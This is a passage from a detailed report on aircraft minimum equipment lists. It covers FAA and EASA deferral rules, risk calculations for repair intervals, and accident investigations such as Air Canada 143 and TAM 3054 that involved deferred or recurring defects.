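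An airline that abuses the privilege of extending its own deadlines and loses it would keep its MEL, but would presumably have to ask the FAA before each extension. The guidance doesn't define abuse. The FAA's *Configuration Deviation List, Minimum Equipment List, and Nonessential Equipment and Furnishings* (2019), an order on foreign airlines that fly US-registered aircraft, gives some idea of which reasons the agency considers inadequate. Inspectors may not grant those airlines further extensions because of financial difficulties or lack of planning. They may grant them when high demand or production problems make parts unavailable, if the airline can document this.

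Losing D095 itself would be far more serious, because the airline could no longer defer repairs under its MEL. The operations inspector may begin removing this authorisation if an airline takes no active steps to update its MEL. The threat gives the FAA considerable power over an airline that ignores a revision, but carrying it out could ground many aircraft for minor faults.

### Manufacturers begin publishing the lists

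Under the established process, the FAA publishes, distributes and maintains every master list in its own online database. The FAA's *New Master Minimum Equipment List Publication Process* (2024) describes an alternative that the agency was testing by July 2024. A manufacturer that volunteers for the new process drafts the list, publishes it on its own website and distributes it. The FAA posts a signed approval page in its database, with a link to the manufacturer's site. The manufacturer's list is valid only with that page attached, and the FAA told its inspectors to check for the page before using a list to approve an airline's MEL.

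The FAA formally established the process in January 2026. In May it issued the FAA's *Supplement to N 8900.707, New Master Minimum Equipment List Publication Process* (2026), which clarifies and revises the wording of the approval page. The agency restricts the full supplement to its internal network, although it posts the approval pages publicly. By June the manufacturer-driven process was "in full swing", according to Aviation Week's *FAA Lauds New, OEM-Centric MMEL Process*, and the FAA was planning further changes to streamline it. (OEM stands for original equipment manufacturer.)

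During the trial, manufacturers could make readers open a free account to see a list. By August 2026, the FAA required public access without passwords, accounts or firewalls. It also reserved the right to revise a list itself and publish it in its own database if the manufacturer does not make a revision the FAA wants.

A final phase, which the FAA expects in 2027, should let manufacturers choose any layout that contains the required elements. The agency compares this to flight manuals, which differ between manufacturers but follow a required framework. Airlines that fly several makes of aircraft may then have to work from master lists with quite different layouts.

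The FAA says it made the change for efficiency. It says the new process gets lists to airlines sooner and that everyone involved has received it well, but it gives no figures for the time saved.

The change seems to have drawn no published criticism about manufacturers' influence. That influence is of some concern, because a manufacturer has a commercial interest in an aircraft that can keep flying with broken equipment, and whoever drafts a list chooses the wording that reviewers start from. However, manufacturers also proposed the entries under the established process, and the Aircraft Evaluation Division still decides whether to permit each one.

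The FAA still signs the approval of each master list, but it has delegated more in other areas. In July, it allowed Boeing to resume issuing airworthiness certificates, under FAA oversight, for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, after eight months of data on production quality (FAA, 2026).

### How Europe and Canada divide the work

European manufacturers have had this larger role for longer. They develop the master list and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves it, according to *CS-MMEL Issue 2*, the agency's specifications for these lists. The document states that the lists have a commercial purpose, which is to improve the use of aircraft and make air transport more convenient and economical. The FAA's new process brings American practice closer to the European one.

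The list has a different legal status in Europe. Since 2014 it has been part of the operational suitability data, which also cover other operational matters that EASA evaluates during certification. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) defines these data as part of the aircraft's type certificate. The certificate holder must supply a complete set, and any changes, to every known EU operator of the aircraft, according to EASA's *Operational Suitability Data (OSD) Master Minimum Equipment List (MMEL)*. European manufacturers are therefore legally required to provide the list, which American manufacturers publish voluntarily.

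EASA already lets manufacturers choose the layout, as the FAA plans to do. Its *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014) allows any format that the agency accepts, provided that the list includes its approval status, an explanatory preamble and the items. European manufacturers may also have more freedom over small changes. According to SASSOFIA (2022), an aviation training company, EASA allows approved design organisations to approve minor changes to master lists themselves, a power that the FAA's new process does not include.

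Each country's aviation authority, not EASA, normally approves the airlines' own lists. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) still uses rules inherited from EU law. The CAA's *ARO.OPS.205 Minimum equipment list approval* requires it to assess each item an airline adds or changes. The CAA also approves one-off exceptions for aircraft that fall outside the airline's own MEL but stay within the master list.

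The British rules are less specific than the American guidance on some points. The CAA's *ORO.MLR.105 Minimum equipment list* requires airlines to adopt changes to the master list within "acceptable timescales", while the FAA gives them 90 days. The CAA considers (M) and (O) procedures integral to keeping a flight acceptably safe, but its *GM1 ORO.MLR.105(g) Minimum equipment list* lets it choose whether to ask for the finished procedures before approving an MEL. FAA reviewers are supposed to verify that an airline has fully developed them.

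The CAA asks for the name and position of the staff who control extensions. It also expects the people who authorise extensions to have suitable technical or operational training, according to its *AMC1 ORO.MLR.105(f) Minimum equipment list*.

EASA and the FAA disagree about whether private operators need their own MELs. In the US, these operators can get a version of D095 that lets them use the master list instead. According to NBAA (2024), the trade association for business aviation, EASA considers that this does not comply with ICAO's standards, because a list must fit the individual aircraft, its routes and the kinds of flight it makes. The CAA's *GM1 ORO.MLR.105(a) Minimum equipment list* gives a similar reason for requiring operators to write their own lists, and adds that the lists should reflect where spare parts and maintenance are available. American airlines already have to write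 their own lists, so EASA's objection does not apply to them.

Transport Canada allows third parties to approve airlines' MELs as delegates of the minister, so a government inspector does not have to approve each one. Its manual also provides for audits of operators' lists.

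## What engineering analysis says about the added risk

Before a regulator lets airlines fly with a broken item, someone has to judge how much more dangerous those flights become. The FAA asks applicants what the next most critical failure would be, but not how likely it is. EASA's specifications for master lists go further, covering what a manufacturer must analyse for each entry, when the analysis needs probabilities, and how those probabilities limit the time an aircraft may fly without the item.

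### The loss, the next failure and the outside event

The manufacturer first assesses what the aircraft can no longer do and how much harder the crew has to work. Certification engineers grade failures on a scale from no safety effect to minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A catastrophic failure would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of those aboard. EASA accepts a grade of minor or better, assessed with the entry's restrictions and procedures in place.

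The grade from the original certification may not fit a flight that departs with the item already broken, because it can describe a failure in flight. EASA gives the example of a function that is lost until the crew reconfigures a system by hand. That loss might be graded major if it happened in flight, but a crew that knows about the fault before departure can prepare for it. The grade can also be too low, because a small nuisance on one flight may tire a crew that has to work around it on several. The manufacturer may then have to add a restriction, such as flying only by day.

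Next, the manufacturer considers the most harmful further failure. Combined with the deferred item, it must not put the aircraft in a hazardous or catastrophic condition, although EASA accepts some exceptions if a calculation supports them. Many items also protect against events outside the aircraft, which the manufacturer must assess separately. EASA's *CS MMEL.050 Scope* lists windshear, icing, lightning and bird strikes among its examples. For the 737's weather radar, an analyst would therefore consider both a windshear encounter and a failure of the reactive windshear warning.

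Sometimes an emergency procedure depends on one particular unit, even though the aircraft carries two. On some aircraft, a complete electrical failure leaves the crew with only the number one radio, so the airline may defer repair of the number two radio but not the number one. That restriction would be unnecessary on a design that can power either radio in an emergency. EASA therefore does not treat an approval on one aircraft type as proof that the same item may be inoperative on another.

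### How the odds change with the length of a deferral

An invented example shows the effect of time. An aircraft has two identical units and needs only one. Each fails on average once in 10,000 flight hours, and the failure of one does not make the other more likely to fail. The aircraft flies ten hours a day in two-hour flights.

On any one flight, each unit has a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing. If both work at take-off, the chance of losing both is 1 in 5,000 multiplied by 1 in 5,000, or 1 in 25 million. If one is already out, the chance of losing the other, and with it the whole function, is 1 in 5,000. The deferral therefore makes losing the function 5,000 times more likely on that flight.

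The average risk over all flights depends on how often the aircraft flies with one unit out. One unit or the other fails about every 5,000 flight hours. If the airline always waits the full ten days, each failure leads to about 100 hours of flying with one unit out, or about 2% of all flight hours. Multiplying 2% by 2 in 10,000 gives an average of 4 in a million. Flights with both units working add almost nothing to that average.

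| How long the airline waits to repair | Share of flying with one unit out | Average chance of losing both, per flight | Compared with no deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs before the next flight | 0 | 0.04 in a million | – |
| 3 days | 0.6% | 1.2 in a million | 30 times |
| 10 days | 2% | 4 in a million | 100 times |
| 20 days (10 plus a full extension) | 4% | 8 in a million | 200 times |
| 120 days | Almost 20% | Almost 40 in a million | Over 900 times |

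The added risk grows almost in proportion to the deferral interval. A fleet of 100 of these aircraft would make 182,500 flights a year. With ten-day deferrals, one of them would lose both units about every 16 months. With three-day deferrals, this would happen about every four and a half years, and with no deferrals, about every 137 years. No regulator could accept the ten-day figure if losing both units meant losing the aircraft, but it might be tolerable if the crew could still divert and land safely.

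A shorter interval reduces the number of flights with one unit out, but each of those flights still has a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing the other. To protect the people on those flights, the entry has to make the second failure less likely or less harmful. An altitude limit can make it less harmful by shortening the crew's descent.

### The probabilities EASA accepts

EASA requires a numerical analysis only in the more serious cases, where two conditions are met. First, the item contributes to a hazardous or catastrophic failure that the entry's restrictions do not make less severe. Second, without the item, the aircraft is one failure away from a hazardous condition, or one or two away from a catastrophic one. Engineers identify such items with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a particular outcome.

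For these items, EASA sets an objective and an upper limit. Both apply to the hours that the aircraft flies with the item inoperative.

| Severity of the failure | Objective, per flight hour | Upper limit, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Hazardous | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |

If an entry meets the objective, the manufacturer does not need to calculate how long the aircraft may fly. A limited number of entries may fall between the objective and the upper limit, but the manufacturer must review them with EASA and calculate a maximum time for each.

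That calculation works by averaging over the fleet. According to EASA, an item at the upper limit for catastrophic failures may be out for no more than 1% of the fleet's operating time. One per cent of 1 in 10 million is 1 in a billion, which is the average per flight hour that European guidance on system safety normally allows for a catastrophic failure. The maximum time therefore comes to roughly this:

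Maximum flight hours = 0.000000001 ÷ (hourly chance of catastrophe with the item out × hourly failure rate of the item)

Suppose an item fails once in 10,000 hours and its absence puts the aircraft exactly at the upper limit. The formula then gives 100 flight hours. EASA asks the manufacturer to convert this into a standard category, using the most hours the aircraft flies in a day and rounding down. At 15 hours a day, 100 hours is less than seven days, so the item goes into category B, which allows three days. EASA also requires the analysis to account for any extension. Three more days would bring the flying after the day of discovery to 90 hours, which is still under 100.

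The two-unit example would fail these tests if losing both units were hazardous or catastrophic. With one unit out, the other has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing per flight hour. That is ten times EASA's upper limit for a hazardous failure and 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one. A shorter repair interval would not help, because the limit applies to every hour flown with the item out. The manufacturer would have to show that the crew could cope with losing both units, or leave the item off the list.

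Averaging also means that some passengers bear more risk than others. At the upper limit for a catastrophic failure, people on an aircraft with the item inoperative face 100 times the average probability that certification normally allows for that failure. Flights with the item working bring the fleet average back down. EASA's *Certification Specifications and Guidance Material for Master Minimum Equipment List (CS-MMEL)* (2025) amended other parts of the specifications but did not change the probability limits.

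### Engine controls, where engineers calculate the deadline

Computers took over thrust control on new airliner engines in the mid-1980s. Each engine has two control channels, so a fault in one need not affect thrust. Yet delays and cancellations rose after the new systems arrived, according to Prescott and Andrews (2006) in *A comparison of modelling approaches for the time-limited dispatch (TLD) of aircraft*. The rules for releasing an aircraft with a fault were too cautious for controls with so much backup. Regulators and manufacturers responded with time-limited dispatch, which lets an aircraft fly with known engine-control faults for a period that engineers calculate.

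The standard methods are in *Guidelines for Time-Limited-Dispatch (TLD) Analysis for Electronic Engine Control Systems* (2018), which the engineering society SAE International first issued in 1997. The FAA's *Policy for Time Limited Dispatch (TLD) of Engines Fitted With Full Authority* (2001) clarified an earlier policy without changing its basic intent.

The event that engineers want to prevent is loss of thrust control. As Prescott and Andrews report the FAA's policy, it may happen on average no more than ten times per million flight hours, a figure that matches what regulators required of the older hydromechanical controls. Each fault then goes into a category according to how often thrust control would fail while that fault is present:

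| Losses of thrust control per million flight hours, with the fault present | Category |
|---|---|
| Below 75 | Long-time dispatch |
| 75 to 100 | Short-time dispatch |
| Above 100 | No dispatch until repair |

The manufacturer or airline sets the interval for faults that have no effect on thrust control. An engine with a permitted fault can be up to ten times as likely to lose thrust control as the allowed average. These limits are much looser than EASA's limits for catastrophic failures, presumably because an airliner can fly on its other engine.

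Prescott and Andrews compared ways of calculating the intervals, using a simple two-channel system with a power supply and a processor in each channel. They fixed the short interval at 200 flight hours and looked for the maximum long interval that kept the average at or below ten losses per million hours.

| Method | Longest acceptable interval, in flight hours |
|---|---|
| Time-weighted average, original version | 1,050 |
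| Time-weighted average, revised version | 1,300 |
| Markov model with single faults | 1,450 |
| Simulation, mechanics clear every fault at each deadline | 1,650 |
| Simulation, mechanics repair only the latest fault behind the deadline | 1,400 |

Much like the invented example above, the time-weighted average multiplies the share of time in each faulty state by the failure rate in that state. A Markov model represents the system as moving between states at fixed rates. The simulation generates random failures over many operating lifetimes. For an aircraft that flies 15 hours a day, changing only the method moves the deadline from 70 days to 110.

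Maintenance practice also matters. If mechanics repair only the latest fault, the Markov model allows slightly too long an interval, because it underestimates the failure rate by 2% to 7%. Prescott and Andrews acknowledge that airlines may not repair engines this way, but the result made them doubt whether the standard methods always keep the average below ten per million.

In most of those comparisons, the simpler methods overestimated the risk, which is safer than underestimating it. But *The Safe Dispatch of Aircraft with Known Faults* (Prescott and Andrews, 2008) found that, for a different system, a Markov model that included pairs of faults generally gave lower failure rates than the simulation. Every method also needs good data. *Modeling and specification of time-limited dispatch categories for commercial aircraft* (Prescott and Andrews, 2008) found that the Markov results depended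 largely on failure rates that are very difficult to determine.

A fault can also outlast its calculated interval. Airlines often find long-time faults through regular inspections and don't know when each one began, so they assume it began halfway between two inspections and count from there. If the inspections are as far apart as the rules allow, a fault that began just after one of them could last twice the interval. A particular aircraft's exposure can therefore exceed the limit even though the average stays within it.

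When an aircraft manufacturer takes a repair deadline from the engine analysis, EASA puts the item in category A and allows no extension. The manufacturer must also check for effects that the engine analysis normally leaves out. For example, some faults make the engine burn more fuel, which matters on long flights far from an airport.

### Where three, ten and 120 days come from

The standard repair intervals are based much more on judgement than on calculation. EASA's specifications define them without deriving them from failure rates, and state that dispatch times "should primarily be based on operational considerations". Where a calculation exists, it sets a maximum, but EASA's guidance does not let the manufacturer go beyond the ten days of category C, even if the calculation would allow months.

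EASA has three tests for category D, the 120-day category, and none involves a probability. The crew must not rely on the item routinely, their training and habits must not depend on it, and its absence must not add to their work. The category is normally for optional equipment, such as a spare beyond what the rules require.

Workload also seems to explain EASA's model entry for autopilots on commercial flights. An airline has ten days to repair a failed autopilot if another one works, but only three if none does. EASA suggests that a display that guides the pilot's steering may need a shorter repair interval if crews rely on it heavily or have little training in flying without it. These distinctions are sensible, but they come from knowledge of how pilots work, not from a formula.

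Other limits come from the law. European airspace rules require aircraft to transmit certain data to air traffic control and allow at most three days without that function, so EASA's entry allows three days. For aircraft certified under simpler safety rules, engineers may count failures instead of estimating probabilities. If two more independent failures would be catastrophic, the item goes into category B or a shorter interval, although category C may be acceptable if safety margins are unchanged.

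Judgement has influenced even the engine intervals. EASA's draft guidance seemed to attribute a short interval of 125 flight hours to a request from operators. A commenter on the draft did not dispute that origin, but pointed out that more recent certifications had justified longer times.

A calendar deadline cannot give every item the same risk. One aircraft may fly 50 hours in ten days and another 150, so the second has three times the exposure. Failure rates also differ between items, but category C gives all its items the same ten days. Calendar deadlines are practical because a mechanic or dispatcher can check a date without reliability data.

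### Several faults at once

A list with 300 entries has 44,850 possible pairs and almost 4.5 million possible sets of three, so no manufacturer could assess every combination by hand. EASA prohibits using two entries together when one item is part of the justification for flying without the other. The manufacturer must account for other cumulative effects only "as far as practicable", which leaves the airline to judge the rest.

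The second system that Prescott and Andrews modelled shows how two acceptable faults can become unacceptable together. When one component failed, the rate of thrust control loss was only 0.018 per million hours. When a function in the other channel failed, the rate was 75. An aircraft could fly with either fault alone, but with both, the rate rose to 110 and the aircraft had to stay on the ground. When the same component failed together with the equivalent function in its own channel, the rate stayed at 75 and the aircraft could still fly, because the loss of that function had already stopped the channel working.

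Such combinations are easier to find within one engine control system than across a whole aircraft. For example, if an airliner is flying with one of its two air-conditioning units out and the other fails, the crew may have to descend quickly. Spoilers, the panels that rise from the top of the wing, help the aircraft do that. If the airline has also deferred a repair to some of the spoilers, the aircraft will descend more slowly. Master lists put air conditioning in chapter 21 and flight controls in chapter 27, so someone checking one entry could easily miss the other unless the manufacturer has written the connection into a proviso.

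### What the calculations take for granted

The two-unit example assumes that the units fail independently, but they may share a power supply, a design flaw or a mechanic who made the same mistake on both. If 1% of each unit's failures have a cause that disables both at once, the chance of losing both on a flight that starts with both working rises from 4 in 100 million to about 2 in a million. Deferring repairs for ten days would then triple the average risk instead of multiplying it by 100, but only because the risk without deferral is already much higher.

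A first failure may also mean that the second unit is more likely to fail, perhaps because both came from the same bad batch. If the remaining unit is ten times as likely to fail as the calculation assumes, the average with ten-day deferrals rises from 4 to about 40 in a million. Some entries make independence a condition of the deferral. For example, EASA's 2025 guidance allows a commercial aircraft two flights with no working long-range HF radio if, among other conditions, its satellite voice link uses two independent service providers.

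The analysis also depends on the remaining equipment working. Under EASA's model definitions, an item counts as operative unless someone has reported or knows that it is malfunctioning. A proviso that the second unit must be operative therefore does not require anyone to test it, unless the entry also says that staff must verify that it works. If the second unit has failed without anyone noticing, the aircraft takes off with neither unit working.

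EASA gives particular attention to cases where two more failures would cause a catastrophe and one of them could go unnoticed for more than one flight. Where practical, it wants the entry to rule this out, for example by requiring a check before each flight. The manufacturer must report and review any cases that remain.

Finally, the calculations assume that mechanics identify the right fault and that everyone completes the required procedures. EASA's formula has no term for a mechanic who deactivates the wrong unit, or for a crew that never hears about an altitude limit. Even rare mistakes can matter, because the calculated chance of a catastrophic failure can be no higher than 1 in 10 million per flight hour, and people rarely perform any task that reliably. Investigators have traced accidents to deferrals in which assumptions like these turned out to be wrong.

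## What accident investigations found about deferred and recurring defects

In four accidents between 1983 and 2014, people knew about a fault but misunderstood it, mishandled it or cleared it without fixing it. A fifth aircraft, which crashed in India in 2025, had several deferred defects still open, but investigators have not linked them to the crash.

### Air Canada 143: a flight the list did not allow

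On 23 July 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel on its way from Ottawa to Edmonton. The captain, an experienced glider pilot, landed it without engine power on a disused military airfield at Gimli, Manitoba. All 69 people aboard survived, according to the Aviation Safety Network, an online accident database. A judge led the public inquiry, whose *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (Lockwood, 1985) describes in detail how people used the MEL that day.

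The report's section *The Factual Circumstances of the Accident* explains that the events began with a proper deferral. During a routine check in Edmonton the night before, technician Conrad Yaremko found all three fuel gauges blank. A processor with two channels drove the gauges, and one channel was normally enough. Yaremko pulled the circuit breaker for channel 2, which brought the gauges back, and marked the breaker with yellow tape.

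Air Canada's MEL allowed the aircraft to fly with one channel inoperative if staff confirmed the fuel load after each refuelling and the flight management computer still showed fuel data. The ground crew measured the fuel with sticks built into the wings, and the pilots checked the figures. The aircraft then flew to Montreal via Ottawa with all its gauges working.

In Montreal, Jean Ouellet came aboard to measure the fuel again. He had recently learned in training that if one channel failed, the other would take over by itself, so he couldn't see why Yaremko had pulled the breaker. He pushed it back in to run a test, and the gauges went blank. He wanted to replace the processor, but there was no spare in Montreal. Then the fuel truck arrived, and he forgot about the breaker.

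The new captain, Pearson, was not surprised to find the gauges blank. After meeting the previous captain near the car park, he believed the aircraft had been flying without gauges for at least a day and a half. Yaremko had written in the logbook that he found the gauges blank, but not that he had restored them. The breaker was still taped, so it looked untouched.

Pearson looked up the MEL and found two relevant entries. One covered the loss of a processor channel. The other required at least two of the three gauges to work, which ruled out the flight. He testified that he understood this but believed that Maintenance Central, Air Canada's maintenance control office, could overrule the list in the cockpit because it held a fuller master version. Maintenance Central had not cleared the aircraft, but Pearson said a technician had told him it had. Both technicians denied saying so, and Lockwood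 did not decide who was right.

Pearson's belief had some basis in how the airline worked. In the 1960s, Air Canada's list was called the Minimum Equipment Guide and did not bind pilots. The airline made it compulsory in 1970, and Transport Canada made such lists compulsory in 1977. But Air Canada's director of operations engineering told the inquiry that pilots were still asking for and getting "illegal relief" from the list, which he estimated happened about twice a month.

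Two months after the accident, maintenance control told another 767 captain that he could keep flying with a fault because the master list allowed it. He answered that he would use only the list on the aircraft, and that the aircraft would stay in Ottawa until someone fixed the fault. A Boeing representative had given maintenance control a copy of the master list, contrary to Air Canada's policy.

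Without gauges, the Montreal crew depended on the measuring sticks and some arithmetic. The sticks and a set of tables gave them the volume of fuel in litres, but they needed its weight in kilograms. They multiplied by 1.77, the weight of a litre of fuel in pounds, and took the result for kilograms. Lockwood reconstructed the calculation:

| Step | What the crew probably worked out | Correct figure |
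|---|---|---|
| Fuel already in the tanks | 7,682 litres | 7,682 litres |
| Weight of that fuel | 13,597 "kilograms" (really pounds) | 6,180 kg |
| Still needed to reach 22,300 kg | 8,703 "kilograms" | 16,120 kg |
| Fuel to add | 4,916 litres, rounded to 5,000 | 20,036 litres |

The aircraft left with about half the fuel the pilots thought it had. They asked for a second check in Ottawa, but that check used almost the same wrong factor and gave the answer they expected.

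Air Canada had not clearly assigned this calculation to anyone. On older aircraft of that size, a third crew member had done it, but the 767 flew with two pilots. The airline's senior 767 pilots thought it was a maintenance task, but the senior director of maintenance said it was not, and that he didn't know whose it was. The inquiry spent much time on what the symbols (M) and (O) in the list meant. Lockwood concluded that the documents seemed to give the task to maintenance, but that no one in maintenance understood this or had been trained to do it.

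Air Canada's lawyer described the gauges, the MEL and the manual fuel check as three safety nets that had failed for unrelated reasons. Lockwood disagreed because the failures were linked. The crew turned to the MEL only because the gauges were blank, and needed the manual check only because they went ahead without gauges. An analyst who treated the three as independent and multiplied their chances of failure would have greatly underestimated the risk.

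The airline also argued that pilots had to follow the list strictly because they no longer learned enough about how an aircraft works to judge a failed system themselves. This is a good argument for a binding list, but Lockwood pointed out that it holds only if the entries are easy to understand, and he found that the fuel entries were not.

Lockwood's *Recommendations With Respect to Aviation Safety* lists several changes Air Canada made. New tables converted stick readings directly to kilograms. Pilots and maintenance staff each had to calculate the fuel weight independently and compare results. The airline also bought more spare processors and introduced a separate log for defects. Lockwood wanted it to tell all its staff, not just pilots, that only the list aboard the aircraft counted. He also recommended hard collars for deactivated circuit breakers so that nobody could easily push them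 back in.

The fuel gauges on Air Canada's two newest 767s kept failing. Between October 1984 and early March 1985, the two aircraft had 48 recorded faults in the fuel system, including about 20 cases of blank gauges, and mechanics changed the processor eight times.

### TAM 3054: a valid deferral and a lever in the wrong place

On 17 July 2007, an Airbus A320 belonging to the Brazilian airline TAM landed on a wet runway at Congonhas airport in São Paulo, failed to slow down and hit a building. The crash killed all 187 people aboard and 12 on the ground. SKYbrary's *A320, São Paulo Congonhas Brazil, 2007* summarises the investigation by CENIPA, Brazil's accident investigation centre.

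Four days earlier, TAM had released the aircraft under its MEL with one of its two thrust reversers locked out. Reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards to help slow the aircraft after landing. The deferral was valid and came with an (O) procedure. Pilots had to bring both thrust levers back to idle before touchdown and then move both into reverse, although only one reverser would respond. In a message a week after the crash, Airbus (2007) confirmed that TAM's list contained the current version of this procedure.

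The flight recorder showed instead that the left lever moved to idle and then into reverse, while the right one, for the engine without a reverser, stayed in the climb power position. The A320's ground spoilers, panels on the wings that help the brakes grip, do not deploy after landing if a lever is that far forward. Without the spoilers, the automatic brakes did not come on either. The pilots pressed the brake pedals as hard as they could, but the aircraft was still moving at almost 100 knots when it hit the building.

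The missing reverser did not cause the overrun. CENIPA's investigators calculated that with the levers in those positions the aircraft would have needed more than 2,000 metres to stop, even without counting the right engine's thrust, and the runway was 1,945 metres long. But the deferral probably made the mistake more likely. A pilot with two working reversers has good reason to move the levers together, but with one locked out it is tempting to treat that engine's lever differently, which the procedure existed to prevent.

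According to the Aviation Safety Network, the procedure also added 55 metres to the calculated landing distance, and the crew did not use the procedure. The extra distance might have made a pilot reluctant to use it on a short, wet runway, but nobody can know whether that influenced this pilot.

FlightGlobal reported that investigators could not confirm the position of the right lever from the wreckage. They therefore considered whether a correctly placed lever had sent the engine a false signal. They put the odds of such a failure during landing at one in 25 billion flight hours and judged it highly unlikely. The recorded data are strong evidence that the lever was misplaced, but they do not prove it.

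Other defences were also missing. Airbus had developed a warning for a lever left above idle during landing, but the regulator had not made it compulsory and TAM had not installed it. The co-pilot, who had trained as a captain, had only 237 hours on the A320. The regulator had considered requiring working reversers at Congonhas since at least April 2006, but did not make it a formal rule until after the crash. An airline is supposed to fit its MEL to its routes, and this runway left much less room for error than most.

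A condition like this one has to work at every landing until the airline makes the repair. If crews get it wrong once in 1,000 landings, an aircraft that makes five flights a day for ten days has about a 1 in 20 chance of at least one mistake. Most of those mistakes would do no harm on a long, dry runway.

CENIPA recommended that TAM stress strict adherence to the MEL's reverser procedure. It also asked airlines to consider barring aircraft with locked-out reversers from the airports they classed as special, and asked the regulator to evaluate training for such landings.

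### Spanair 5022: a symptom that may have hidden a second fault

A Spanair MD-82 crashed just after take-off from Madrid on 20 August 2008, killing 154 of the 172 people aboard. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that increase the wings' lift at low speed. The take-off warning system should have sounded a horn but did not.

The aircraft had already taxied out once that day and come back. A probe that measures the outside air temperature was showing 104 degrees Celsius, according to La Voz de Lanzarote's *One year since the accident that took the lives of 154 people*, an account of the investigators' provisional report. The probe's heater, which keeps ice off it in flight, was running on the ground, where it should have been off. Staff disconnected the heater. The minimum equipment list allowed an MD-82 to fly without probe heating as long as it avoided icing,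 so the aircraft could leave.

That entry was for a heater that doesn't heat, but this heater was working at the wrong time, so the question was why the aircraft had switched it on. SKYbrary's *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008* reports that Spain's accident investigation commission, the CIAIAC, found that staff had applied the MEL incorrectly. The commission could not establish a link between that mistake and the accident.

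The heater problem and the silent take-off warning may be connected through a relay known as R2-5, which helps signal to the aircraft's systems whether the aircraft is on the ground or in the air. The probe heater should work only in the air and the take-off warning only on the ground, and both depend on this relay. If it wrongly signalled that the aircraft was flying, the heater would come on and the warning horn would stay silent. A relay fault would therefore explain both problems, and by disconnecting the heater, staff would have removed the only visible sign of it.

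Other incidents support this explanation. SKYbrary's summary mentions many earlier cases worldwide in which a failed take-off warning coincided with a fault in the probe heating. The CIAIAC's report IN-022/2007 describes an earlier flight that left Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted. The warning horn did not sound because the aircraft was in flight mode, and the crew found that the circuit breaker for a ground control relay had tripped. The incident proves that a false signal can silence the warning, but it does not prove that this happened in Madrid.

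The commission's final report, *Report A-032/2008*, covers the relay, the heater circuit and the warning system. The provisional report had said that a fault in the relay could account for the problems with both the heater and the horn. That explanation is plausible and perhaps the most likely one, but the investigators could not reliably establish why the warning failed.

The crew, not the relay, left the flaps up. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the commission found that the crew failed to select the flaps, did not cross-check the lever and indicator lights, skipped the flap check while taxiing, and made only a nominal final check. The silent horn was a contributing factor. Lacagnina (2012), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, adds that the pilots did not recognise the stall and made it worse.

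The *Revisión Independiente* (2012) from COPAC, Spain's professional body for airline pilots, argued that parts of the report could lead readers to misunderstand its conclusions, and that the report did not achieve the purpose of an accident investigation.

If the warning system had already failed, testing it after the work on the probe would have revealed the problem, whatever the cause. EASA's definition of "operative" does not require such a test, and the Spanair staff had received a report only about the heater, not the horn.

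### Indonesia AirAsia 8501: a fault that kept coming back

The rudder travel limiter on an Airbus A320 restricts how far the rudder can move at high speed. On one of Indonesia AirAsia's aircraft, it had problems 23 times during 2014, according to AINonline's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015). On 28 December that year, the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea on its way from Surabaya to Singapore, killing all 162 people aboard.

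Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the fault to a cracked solder joint, which interrupted the electrical connection in both limiter channels. The aircraft had two channels so that one could fail safely, but the same kind of damage affected both. AeroInside's *Indonesia Asia A320 over Java Sea on Dec 28th 2014* (2015) says the report also listed the airline's way of analysing its maintenance data as a contributing factor, because it left the repeated faults unresolved and they returned at shorter and shorter intervals.

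During the last flight the warning came on four times, at 6:01, 6:09, 6:13 and 6:15 a.m. (The Jakarta Post, 2015). The crew dealt with the first three by following the instructions on the aircraft's display. After the fourth, one pilot tried to reset the system by pulling a circuit breaker, which was not part of the recommended procedure. Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash* explains that this disconnected the autopilot and changed how the flight controls responded. Nobody made a manual control input for nine seconds. The aircraft then climbed rapidly, and the pilots seem to have misunderstood each other.

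The crew could have flown with the limiter fault, which was a nuisance, and the accident followed from how they responded to it. But the crew would have had no reason to touch the breaker if the airline had found the cracked joint in the previous 12 months.

Staff cleared the fault each time and returned the aircraft to service with nothing outstanding, so the airline had no repair deadline, as it would have had with a deferral. But even if it had deferred every fault for the ten days that category C allows, it could have gone the whole year without missing a deadline, because the faults came about every 16 days on average.

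Transport Canada allows a new interval to start only if staff have done and documented proper fault-finding, which addresses part of this problem. To address the rest, an airline has to count how often a fault returns and, after a certain number of repeats, treat it as one unsolved defect. The accident report's criticism of AirAsia's data analysis supports the same conclusion.

On the AirAsia aircraft, mechanics followed the manual 23 times without fixing the joint. One man quoted in The Jakarta Post called repeated trouble "a normal thing" and saw no problem if mechanics followed the manual each time. Repeat defects are common. Indian inspectors found them in 191 of the Air India Group's 267 aircraft, according to The Independent's *Seven out of 10 Air India aircraft have recurring technical defects*.

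### Air India 171: open deferrals without a known connection

An Air India Boeing 787 crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people, including 19 on the ground. The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026) reports early findings that the engines lost power after their fuel control switches moved to the cutoff position.

The aircraft also had open deferrals. A copy of the preliminary report, posted online as *Air India Crash Report* (2025), lists four category C items: the flight deck door camera system, the airport map display, the core data network and the flight deck printer. The airline deferred them on 9 June for the full ten days allowed, until 19 June, and the aircraft crashed on the third day. Republic World's *Was the Boeing Dreamliner That Crashed in Ahmedabad Unfit for Takeoff?* also mentions a category A item, the performance of the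 system that feeds nitrogen into the fuel tanks to reduce the risk of fire. All five items were reportedly within their limits.

Republic World said that so many deferred items raised broader questions. The number alone is a poor measure of how serious the defects were, because a printer or a map display counts as much as a pair of brakes would. None of the five items controls the fuel supply to the engines, and the preliminary report does not link them to the crash.

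The investigation was still ongoing in August 2026. The German aviation site aero.de reported in *Indien* (2026) that there was no full report yet, and that India had partly backed away from the theory that the fuel switches malfunctioned. The final report could still include findings about the deferrals, but nothing published so far identifies them as a cause.

### Four types of failure

The four completed investigations describe different failures, which call for different remedies.

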